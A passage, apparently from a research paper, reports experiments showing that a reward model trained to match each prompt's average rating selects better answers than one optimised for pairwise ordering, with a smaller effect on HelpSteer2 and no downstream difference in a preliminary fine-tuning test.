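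The matched training experiment supports the same conclusion. The reward model trained to match each prompt's average rating selected better answers from the whole pool, although it ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly. This advantage appeared with all five random seeds and at both model sizes. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the experiment on HelpSteer2, where human ratings hardly differ between prompts, the advantage was 0.06 points instead of 0.12. They also ran a preliminary test of whether better selection improves a language model trained on the selected answers, and found no difference between filtering the data by raw scores and by centred scores.
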